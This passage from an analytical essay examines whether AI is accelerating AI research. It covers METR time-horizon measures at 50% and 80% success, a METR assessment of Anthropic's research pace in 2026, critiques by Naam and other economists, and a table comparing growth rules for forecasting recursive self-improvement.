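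His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts imply. This may depend on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR-style curves to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. Two groups are too few for much confidence, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but the calculation suggests that agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

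Which success rate matters for a loop depends on the consequences of a failure. If a program can check the result, a 50% success rate is good enough because the agent can try again. If a mistake goes unnoticed until a training run has finished, even 80% is poor. Naam is right that mistakes of this kind are more common in real work than in METR's original tasks.

### Has the pace doubled?

None of these series measures whether AI makes AI improve faster. When METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, it considered separately whether the new model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. At that time, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

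By then METR was partway through a longer study of the company's internal data, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

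This goes further than Anthropic's finding but doesn't quite contradict it. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. The estimate also changed as new data came in. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic published a figure of at least 1.5 in September and later one of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when unreleased models were included. He was not surprised by the result, because he had already concluded that AI was speeding up the research. He considers the situation grim.

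Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

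Naam has another explanation, and thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. OpenAI's figures give this view some support. On its internal version of the Epoch index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch's 14. The two companies may have benefited differently from AI, but if a loop had doubled the pace of the whole field, OpenAI's figure should clearly show it.

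"Twice as fast" also needs a scale on which a point means the same at every level, since it compares gains among weak models with gains among strong ones. If points are easier to gain at higher levels, the rate of gain on the index can double without any change in the research. One could instead ask how much later Anthropic would have reached its present level without AI, because the answer is in months whatever the scale. Nobody can observe that delay directly, so the nearest substitute would be a randomized trial of the kind Cunningham and colleagues propose.

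Even if AI alone had exactly doubled the index's yearly rise, that would not determine how fast the index will rise in the future. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. The table shows how long each 30-point rise would take under three rules that fit this history equally well.

| Stretch of 30 points | Pace doubles with each stretch | Pace rises by 15 points a year with each stretch | Pace doubled once |
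|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Third | 6 months | 8 months | 1 year |
| Fourth | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| All later ones | 3 months in total | No limit | No limit |

Under the first rule, the index and the time horizon both become infinite at the end of year 4. Under the second, the index grows roughly exponentially and the horizon roughly double-exponentially, without a singularity. Under the third, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating. The first two rules first differ in the third stretch, where the first implies a pace of 60 points a year and the second 45. The interval around METR's estimate on Anthropic's index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a measurement no more precise than that could not distinguish the two paces.
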